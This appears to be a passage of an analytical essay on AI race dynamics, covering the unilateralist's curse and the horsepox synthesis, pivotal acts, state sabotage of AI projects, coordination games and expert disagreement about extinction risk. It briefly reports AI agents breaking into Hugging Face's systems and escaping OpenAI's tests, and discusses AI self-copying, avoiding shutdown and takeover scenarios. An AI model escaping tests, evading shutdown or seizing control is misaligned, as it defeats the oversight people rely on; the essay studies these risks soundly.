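Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also weaken the most attractive remedy, a majority vote. If all the parties made exactly the same error, five would be no more likely than one to carry out the harmful project, and the chance would stay at 16%. A majority vote would not lower it, because all five votes would be the same. If half of the variance in the errors is common to everyone, the chance that at least one of five parties acts is about 41%, compared with 58% when errors are independent, but the chance that a majority wrongly approves rises from 3% to about 11%.

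Shared optimism makes wrongful action more common. If the hope of profit raised every party's estimate by half a standard deviation, a single party would wrongly go ahead 31% of the time, and at least one of five would do so 84% of the time. The curse accounts only for the increase from 31% to 84%. The single party's increase from 16% to 31% comes from ordinary bias, which would be a problem even for a company with no rivals.

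### The horsepox virus

In 2016 the virologist David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta made an infectious horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered by mail. Horsepox does not cause disease in people, but it is closely related to smallpox, a deadly disease eradicated by 1980 through worldwide vaccination, and someone could use the same method to recreate the smallpox virus. NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018) reports that the DNA cost about $100,000. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, paid for the work.

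Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether making the horsepox virus was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, quotes Lewis's illustration, in which 100 scientists each decide in good faith whether making the virus would be good for humanity. The virus stays unmade only if all 100 decide against it. If each had a 1% chance of wrongly deciding in favour, there would be a 63% chance of at least one making it.

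Evans did consult other people. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) write that they obtained all the necessary institutional approvals and a legal review, told the World Health Organization (WHO) about their research interests, and asked four Canadian federal agencies to evaluate the paper. In 2015 Evans also told a WHO working group that he was discussing a contract with a company interested in synthesising a pox virus. However, the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research did not learn that the virus existed until Evans, a member, gave an unscheduled talk in November 2016. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at the meeting, told NPR that it was "a unilateral act".

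Two journals then turned down the team's paper, and at least one of them noted that it would raise biosecurity concerns. *PLOS ONE* accepted it after a committee of about seven people had discussed the risks by email for a couple of weeks, without asking outside security experts. The journal published the paper in January 2018, although several people had written to object. Its committee may have been right, but the two refusals could not prevent publication once a third journal agreed.

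Sharing one piece of information might have prevented the synthesis of horsepox. In 2014, Evans tracked down a natural sample of the virus at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). He did not pursue it because he worried that some forgotten restriction on the sample might later stop Tonix from selling a vaccine. Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, told NPR that he learned of the sample only in February 2017, and that he would not have been interested in synthesising the virus if he had known he could get a natural one. Evans said he thought they had discussed it.

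Experts disagreed about whether the benefits justified the risk. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, argues that the case for a horsepox vaccine rested on several doubtful assumptions, since newer smallpox vaccines were already much safer than the old ones and the US government, the only buyer large enough to matter, had said it did not want to fund a new kind. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, also thinks the benefits did not justify the risks. Noyce and Evans reply that recreating smallpox would still take advanced training and facilities that few people have, and that similar techniques could help in treating cancer and developing vaccines. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, agree that such experiments remain difficult, which would stop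 some kinds of attackers.

The case has the structure of the curse but doesn't fit the model perfectly. Tonix was partly seeking profit, since it told investors that an approved vaccine could earn a voucher that might sell for hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody knows how many other laboratories considered making the virus and decided against it for safety reasons. Some may have lacked a reason or the funding to make it. If few had considered it, profit and weak oversight explain the outcome better than the curse.

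The oversight was weak. Lentzos notes that American rules on dangerous biological research would not have covered the experiment, because horsepox was not on their list of pathogens and the funding was private. Even research that the rules do cover needs no collective decision. In January 2020, Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative of smallpox, and almost nobody seemed to notice (Koblentz, 2020, *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose*).

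### Objections to conformity

The most obvious objection to the principle of conformity is that dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues admit that past generations might not have been better off if everyone had followed it. In their 2013 draft, they concede that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun.

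They offer several replies. People may remember the dissenters who succeeded and forget the more numerous ones who failed. Or humanity may, in effect, have taken one big gamble on science and innovation and been lucky. The curse may also have been useful in the past by counteracting excessive deference to authority. If that deference has faded, as it may have in science, where originality now wins prizes, correcting the curse should help. But if people are still too deferential, correcting only the curse could make things worse.

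A LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that people are still too deferential. It cites loyalty to friends, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things as reasons. It concludes that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the costs. Its examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands.

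The post is probably right about most of life, but its examples are not much like releasing a dangerous technology. Slaveholders and Nazis were not well-meaning people who estimated the common good differently. Semmelweis could try handwashing in one clinic and stop if it failed. None of the three examples exposed the whole world to an irreversible danger. The post also claims that where special caution is needed, as with weapons technology, people already understand the harms and altruists who act alone are at most a minor problem. The horsepox case is evidence against this, because Evans and the journal's reviewers seem to have sincerely believed the work would do more good than harm.

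In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for further testing, even if rival researchers would not, because later trials are designed to catch dangerous drugs. Entrepreneurs can likewise pursue ideas that most people think are worthless, since they mainly risk their own and their investors' money.

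According to Armstrong, the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, in poorly regulated areas and for new technologies. In 2016 he thought that future AI, though not the AI of the time, fit all three descriptions. He also thought that large technology companies needed to be more careful than small ones, because they can give a product to many people before any regulator reacts. Both points apply to frontier models today. Somebody may still correct a mistaken release if the developer can withdraw the model, a little as with the malaria drug, but not once the weights are published.

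Whistle-blowers are a harder case. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War which showed that officials had misled the public. Most people with access to it presumably thought nobody should leak it. If Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among them, he would have stayed silent. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the imagined vote could include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted to know. This seems right, since the officials were the ones the documents embarrassed. But it also gives anyone who wants to act alone an easy excuse, because they can imagine a public that approves of almost anything.

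The principle of conformity could also help groups that are already too powerful. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. Everyone else is better off if the bosses find it hard to stick together. Similarly, requiring the leading AI companies to act only by agreement might prevent a reckless release, but it could also help them keep out competitors or hide problems from the public. An employee who thinks such an agreement conceals a danger should not feel bound by it.

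A comment under the LessWrong post adds that the curse depends on everyone pursuing the common good. If one company cares mostly about curing disease and another mostly about preventing catastrophe, they may disagree about a release even when they predict the same results. The formula still gives the chance that somebody acts, but the companies no longer share a standard for judging whether that is too often. In practice they disagree about facts as well as values, and nearly everyone would count an uncontrollable model as a bad result, so the argument still applies to the worst dangers, but it is less clear whether it applies to milder harms.

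Another commenter warns that ten people who all follow the same guru do not provide ten independent opinions, and advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". This is good advice because a group whose members all suppress their doubts to fit in loses the variety of opinion that makes a vote reliable. A company could follow it by protecting employees who disagree, while still requiring a joint decision before anyone acts.

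Any such decision also needs a list of voters. Bostrom and colleagues mostly consider a vote among the parties able to act, because those parties are usually easy to identify. But they describe a case in which two of three such parties favour a project and nearly all of the millions of people it would affect oppose it, and they accept that a wider vote might be morally better. A wider vote would also include people who gave up the ability to act because they thought the project wrong. But some voters might lack the knowledge to judge the project, and it may be impossible to inform them without spreading a dangerous secret. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest excluding any party that intends to ignore the result, since that party would influence the others without giving up anything itself.

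A vote among the few companies able to build frontier models would probably correct some individual errors. It would not correct a bias they all share, such as a commercial interest in releasing models, and it would still leave out the public.

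## Is acting first justified if someone less careful would otherwise do it?

A company can admit that it has no special right to put people at risk and still argue that it should go ahead, because someone less careful will if it doesn't. Sam Altman made this argument to Elon Musk in a May 2015 email that later came out in a lawsuit. He wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men helped to found OpenAI that December.

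Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument about countries in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that not building AI may leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) gives the example that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results.

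The argument is strongest when being ahead lets the careful developer slow down. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei suggested that a developer with a two-year lead could spend six months of it on safety, but would not have that option in an even race.

### When acting first lowers the risk

Suppose a developer's model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a rival's model has a 10% chance. The rival may never act, so the risk of holding back is 10% multiplied by the chance that it does. If acting first prevents the rival from acting, it lowers the total risk only when the rival would otherwise be more than 50% likely to act.

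Suppose that using the technology carries a 5% risk if the developer does it and a 10% risk if a rival does. If the rival is 90% likely to act when the developer holds back, holding back carries a 9% risk, so acting first lowers the risk. If the rival is only 40% likely to act, holding back carries a 4% risk, so acting first raises it, even though the developer is twice as careful as the rival. Acting first lowers the risk only if the rival is more than 50% likely to act.

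But releasing a model doesn't normally stop others from releasing theirs. If the rival remains 90% likely to act, the world must survive both models. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.91, or about 86.4%, so the total risk rises to 13.6%. The table shows this case and some variations, treating the dangers as independent.

| Situation | Risk if the developer holds back | Risk if it acts first |
|---|---|---|
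| Rival 90% likely to act; acting first stops it | 9% | 5% |
| Rival 40% likely to act; acting first stops it | 4% | 5% |
| Rival 90% likely to act in either case | 9% | 13.6% |
| Acting first raises the rival's chance of acting from 40% to 90% | 4% | 13.6% |
| Five rivals, each 90% likely to act in either case | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| Five rivals, each 90% likely to act; acting first stops them all | 37.6% | 5% |

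A developer might also make its rivals safer without stopping them, which is closer to what Amodei says Anthropic is trying to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel to the September essay, Amodei (2026) describes the company's "Race to the Top" as the idea that competitors will copy good practices, partly because they lose recruits to a company known for them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

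If there is one rival and it is 90% likely to act, the developer's influence would have to cut that rival's risk from 10% to below 4.7%, making the rival slightly more careful than the developer it was copying. With five such rivals, cutting each one's risk from 10% to just under 9% would be enough. So influence over a whole industry could justify joining it even if influence over a single competitor would not. But nobody has measured how much safer Anthropic has made other companies, or how much it has sped them up.

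### Who is the careful one?

In practice, the developer estimates these numbers itself and is likely to judge itself too favorably. Altman did not trust Google to go first. Some of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, and Musk later started xAI after losing faith in OpenAI. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares report that some founders said they were so afraid of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that they felt they had to start their own companies. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares consider Hassabis the least bad of the leading laboratory heads.

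Developers who each believe they are the most careful cannot all be right. Suppose four of them each believe that their own risk is 5%, that everyone else's is 10%, and that acting first will stop the others. All four will go ahead. The combined risk is 18.5% if each is as careful as it believes, and 34.4% if each is only as careful as its rivals believe.

Money makes these judgements even less reliable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has a strong incentive to believe the world is safer with it in the lead, though this does not show that the concern was insincere.

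Entering the race also affects what rivals do. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". Anthropic claims in a policy paper that Chinese laboratories have stayed close partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Anthropic wants the US government to prevent this, but if the claim is right and nobody does, every advance by an American company also helps the rivals it was supposed to keep behind.

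In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who faces a choice like the developers'. George opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job in a laboratory that makes them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. Williams thought George might reasonably refuse anyway, because people are responsible for their own actions in a way that they are not responsible for other people's. But George at least has a good argument for accepting, since taking the job keeps the more zealous chemist out of it, whereas founding another AI company usually doesn't stop more zealous developers from doing their work.

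A project can also continue after the danger from a rival has disappeared. Fear of a German atomic bomb drove the Manhattan Project, but in November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but almost nobody followed him. A developer that cites less careful rivals to justify acting first should therefore say in advance what evidence about them would make it stop.

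It is uncertain how much time the United States could spend on safety without losing its lead. *America First*, a newsletter article, questions whether China could overtake the United States. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would change the race by perhaps 1–2%. That seems a good answer to people who oppose modest safety rules because of China. But it doesn't show that the United States could pause alone for several years, since in May 2026 Anthropic claimed only that the American lead was "at least several months".

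### Pivotal acts

If releasing a careful model does not stop careless rivals, a developer who accepts the argument has a reason to look for an action that would. One such action would be a pivotal act, which is a single action by one party that permanently changes the strategic situation, for example by stopping all rivals.

Yudkowsky made the best-known case for acting first in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022). He argued that the leading developer gains little by holding back, because computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. About two years after one party became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do so too. The leader would therefore have to use its AI, while it was still ahead, to prevent anyone from building an unaligned one. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that builds microscopic machines to melt the world's graphics chips. He used it to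 indicate how drastic the act would have to be, and did not recommend it. He also doubted that any AI weak enough to be safe before alignment is solved would be powerful enough to carry out such an act.

In the table's five-rival case, releasing a model adds to a risk that is already very high, while stopping all five rivals reduces it to 5%. But a system able to stop them would probably be far more dangerous than an ordinary frontier model. If it carried a 40% risk, even a successful plan to stop all five would be worse than holding back.

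Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued the same year in "'Pivotal Act' Intentions" that intending such an act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. A company that plans to shut down every competitor by force is planning to violate other people's property rights and other countries' sovereignty. Competitors and other countries that suspect this have good reason to hurry, hide their work or interfere. Trust also breaks down inside the company, because employees who disagree about the right act are disagreeing about what to do to the whole world.

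Critch also argued that even if somebody must stop dangerous AI everywhere, it does not follow that one company must do it alone. The company could demonstrate the danger, and governments could then use their existing authority to control chips and laboratories.

Critch's alternative is realistic only if governments would act competently and in time. Yudkowsky doubted that they would, but he now campaigns for them to act. He and Soares still think that if OpenAI shut down, another company or country would destroy the world instead, and they conclude that the world needs an internationally coordinated halt. So the belief that someone else will act can be as much a reason to stop everyone by agreement as to act first.

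### Sabotage by other states

Other countries might not wait to see whether a pivotal act succeeded. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that when one state approaches superintelligence, its rivals have reason to sabotage the project. They will be at that state's mercy if it keeps control of the system, and may die along with everyone else if it doesn't. The sabotage could begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks on training and go as far as bombing data centres.

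Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think something like it already exists. It is supposed to keep the peace because no state will bid for dominance if it expects others to wreck the attempt.

The prediction that states would sabotage each other's projects is more convincing than the hope that this would produce stability. A better algorithm running inside an existing data centre is harder to recognise than a missile launch, so a state could strike too late or attack a harmless project. A mistaken attack on the data centres of a nuclear-armed state could start the kind of war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

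Sabotage is also a problem for anyone who wants a democratic country to secure a commanding lead. Anthropic thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible and would make it easier to negotiate with China about safety. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. The Effective Altruism Forum post *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination* includes the complaint that Amodei overlooks the "security dilemma", in which one country arms itself for defence and others see this as a threat. A modest lead might encourage talks, but a government that expected to be permanently dominated would have the most reason to attack just before the lead became decisive.

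### The calls to slow down

By September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were saying publicly that the race was too fast. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow the rate at which models improve. One reason was that AI had been speeding up AI development since about the summer. The other was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet.

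Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he now believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

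The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised similar outside oversight, while Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). President Trump, however, said the next day that critics were raising fears of things that "won't happen", and that "whoever wins AI wins".

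More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an appeal asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Anthropic co-founder Clark reproduces the text in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and that the tools for slowing down together do not yet exist.

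Rosenbacke and colleagues say that each company can slow itself but not the others. People who want a slowdown disagree about how to respond. In November Amodei still considered stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. He would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long alignment will take. Lifland expects it to need many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead, so he thinks the United States probably cannot make itself safe alone.

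### A stag hunt

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, think the race is more like a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma, a common explanation for why all these people don't slow down if they want to. In the stag hunt, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays in place. Each could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but the stag would then escape. Everybody prefers the stag, but a hunter who expects someone else to leave will go after a hare. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting whatever the others do, so only outside force can make them cooperate.

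In their comparison, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two developers each get 4 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A developer that thinks its rival has a chance p of slowing down can expect 4p from slowing down and 2 + p from racing, so it should slow down if p is above two-thirds. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma instead of a stag hunt.

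Trust becomes harder with more developers. If a developer has five rivals and each is independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all five do is only 59%. With these payoffs, the developer would race, even though every developer would prefer a joint slowdown.

If Landemore and Tang are right, the developers need assurance more than coercion. Each must be able to check that the others are keeping the agreement, and someone they all trust must confirm it. The promised evaluators are a start, but the companies hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so they cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang suggest a citizens' assembly independent of both companies and states for this role. Rivals have verified each other's promises before. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites.

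The argument's weak point is its claim about what everyone wants. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would also call for everyone to slow down, because that player gains most if only the others do. The executives' statements are therefore weak evidence that they would slow down if their rivals did. Trump's remark suggests that he would rather win than share a slowdown, and some investors probably feel the same. It would be better evidence if the companies accepted evaluators they neither chose nor paid, because a company that meant to cheat would have more to lose by accepting them.

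In a stag hunt, the argument about careless rivals is also partly self-fulfilling, because the chance that a rival acts depends on what it expects others to do. The earlier calculations treated that chance as fixed. A company that says its competitors will certainly go ahead, and races for that reason, gives them a reason to go ahead. It would do better to publicly promise to slow down if the others do, and give them a way to check. Companies cannot always arrange this by themselves, because agreements between competitors can break antitrust law, and Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

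### Acting without authority in an emergency

An emergency can justify doing things that people would normally have no right to do. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Hardly anyone would blame the hiker. A developer might similarly argue that it had to act before a reckless rival did and had no time to ask the public.

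Lawyers call this defence necessity. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state may plead necessity for breaking an obligation only if it had no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The breach must not seriously harm the essential interests of other states or of the international community, and the state cannot use the defence if it helped to cause the emergency. The commission's commentary gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker that ran aground outside British waters off Cornwall in 1967. After attempts to salvage it failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested.

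These articles bind states, not companies, but they are a useful moral test, and a developer that builds a dangerous model first would probably fail it. The developer usually has other options, such as warning governments or offering a joint slowdown. It also exposes everyone to the danger it is trying to prevent, and it has helped create the emergency by racing. But if a developer learned that a rival's model was about to cause a catastrophe, and the authorities could not respond in time, it might be justified in disabling that model, though not every other model in the world.

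Courts have also worried about people judging their own emergencies. In 1884 two shipwrecked English sailors, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens, killed and ate a cabin boy after weeks adrift in a lifeboat. They argued that everyone would otherwise have died. The court convicted them of murder, asking who was to judge such a necessity and noting that they had chosen the weakest person aboard. The Crown reduced their death sentences to six months in prison. An AI developer that pleads necessity is likewise judging an emergency in which it has a stake, and other people bear much of the risk.

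Even someone who was right to act usually owes something afterwards. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court found that the crew had acted sensibly but that the shipowner still had to pay for the damage. Locke thought that rulers could break the law in an emergency for the public good, but that the people should judge afterwards whether the rulers had used this power well.

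A developer could meet these obligations after a limited accident by compensating the victims, publishing what it knew and accepting an independent judgement. It could do none of this after causing human extinction. After a successful pivotal act, it would also be obliged to give back the power it had taken, but nobody else might be strong enough to force it to.

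## What should a decision-maker do when experts disagree about the danger?

Anyone calculating whether to act before a rival needs to estimate how dangerous the technology is. For advanced AI, experts disagree widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists some well-known estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent disaster of similar size. Yann LeCun gives a confident 0%, Geoffrey Hinton about 50% and Eliezer Yudkowsky almost 100%. LeCun and Hinton shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on the same technology.

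### How far apart the experts are

The general public discovered this disagreement in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely calculate the risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads its alignment stress-testing, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he also said the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation.

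Famous individuals are a poor sample, since journalists have little reason to quote somebody who thinks the risk is 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results from May and June 2026. The panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put this chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 5% and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Experts may therefore disagree about the danger partly because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

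The table sets these results beside other studies. The questions differ, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
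| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | about 3% |
| 11 worried experts, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |
| 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, 2023 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same question as the 1,321 researchers | 40–60% |

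The 1,321 researchers were among 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues and were surveyed in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024). The survey asked about extinction in four ways, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave it a chance of at least 10%. Some AI researchers thought the results were biased towards alarm. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, they objected to how the survey framed its questions and to the funding that AI Impacts, the group that ran it, received from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement much concerned with extinction.

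AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a good reply to the charge that worried people were overrepresented in the survey. It says that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%. But respondents who had given the question so little thought are not much of an authority on it.

The format of a survey question can also greatly change the answers when probabilities are small. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" with comparisons such as the chance of a lightning strike. A median of 5% is decent evidence that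 many researchers take the danger seriously, but a decision-maker should not treat it as a measurement of the danger.

Individual experts are also unsure of their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest.

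### Why eight weeks of argument changed so little

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's mind in the 2022 tournament, even though they had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute then looked for the reasons for the disagreement. In spring 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts for eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments.

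The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments, so ignorance does not explain the result very well. Both groups gave powerful AI roughly a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics did not expect this until 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

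The disagreement rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The worried group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader of the study suggested that this was unavoidable, because people who predict something unprecedented cannot point to past cases. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign. Both points have merit, which partly explains why neither side could persuade the other.

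The groups also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests in 2026 are partial evidence of the kind the sceptics wanted, so the sceptics may have changed their estimates since.

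The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it cannot show how AI researchers in general respond to argument. But such stubbornness is common. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked on joint projects with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

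### What disagreement should do to your own belief

Suppose two friends each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are usually right, but one gets $43 and the other $45. The philosopher David Christensen, who used this example in 2007, thinks each should become much less confident and regard the two answers as about equally likely. Philosophers call this a conciliatory view. Adam Elga defended a precise version the same year that gives a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own. A peer is someone you would have thought as likely as you to be right before you learned their conclusion.

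Thomas Kelly argued for a steadfast view in 2005. He held that if one person reasons correctly from the evidence and another makes a mistake, the mistake gives the first person no good reason to abandon their conclusion. He later accepted that a peer's opinion counts for something, but thought the original evidence still counts, so the person who judged it well may stay closer to their initial conclusion.

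The difficulty with Kelly's position is that the person who reasoned badly also feels that they reasoned well. Christensen therefore says that each side must judge the other's reliability without relying on the reasoning in dispute. But philosophers disagree about conciliation too, so someone who accepts it should apparently become less confident in it. I find that awkward for the theory, but it doesn't much help an executive who has just learned that half the safety team expects a disaster. The steadfast view allows the executive to ignore the team only if the executive really has judged the evidence better, and an outsider has no particular reason to assume that.

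Bostrom and colleagues cite a theorem that supports the conciliatory side. Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who started with the same probabilities, and who know each other's current ones, cannot go on disagreeing. But Bostrom and colleagues doubt that the theorem applies to most real disputes, because people start with different probabilities. The sceptics and the worried experts plainly started with different probabilities too.

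Elga noticed a related limit. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many connected questions, so neither would have considered the other a peer. The same is true of the two AI groups. Sceptics can dismiss the worried experts for trusting long theoretical arguments, and the worried experts can dismiss the sceptics for assuming that the future will resemble the past. An official who belongs to neither camp cannot dismiss either so easily.

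### Whose opinion should count for more

The obvious test of whom to believe is each forecaster's record. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament, which had 169 participants. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

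This counts somewhat against the sceptics, because the danger depends partly on how fast AI improves. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their view of long-term risk. So a decision-maker can't use accuracy on short-term questions to choose whom to trust about extinction.

A decision-maker can also check how much each expert knows about AI safety. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience of machine learning and got 111 responses. The respondents fell roughly into two camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool that people could switch off if it misbehaved, and the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. Of all respondents, 63% knew little or nothing of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with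 very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety.

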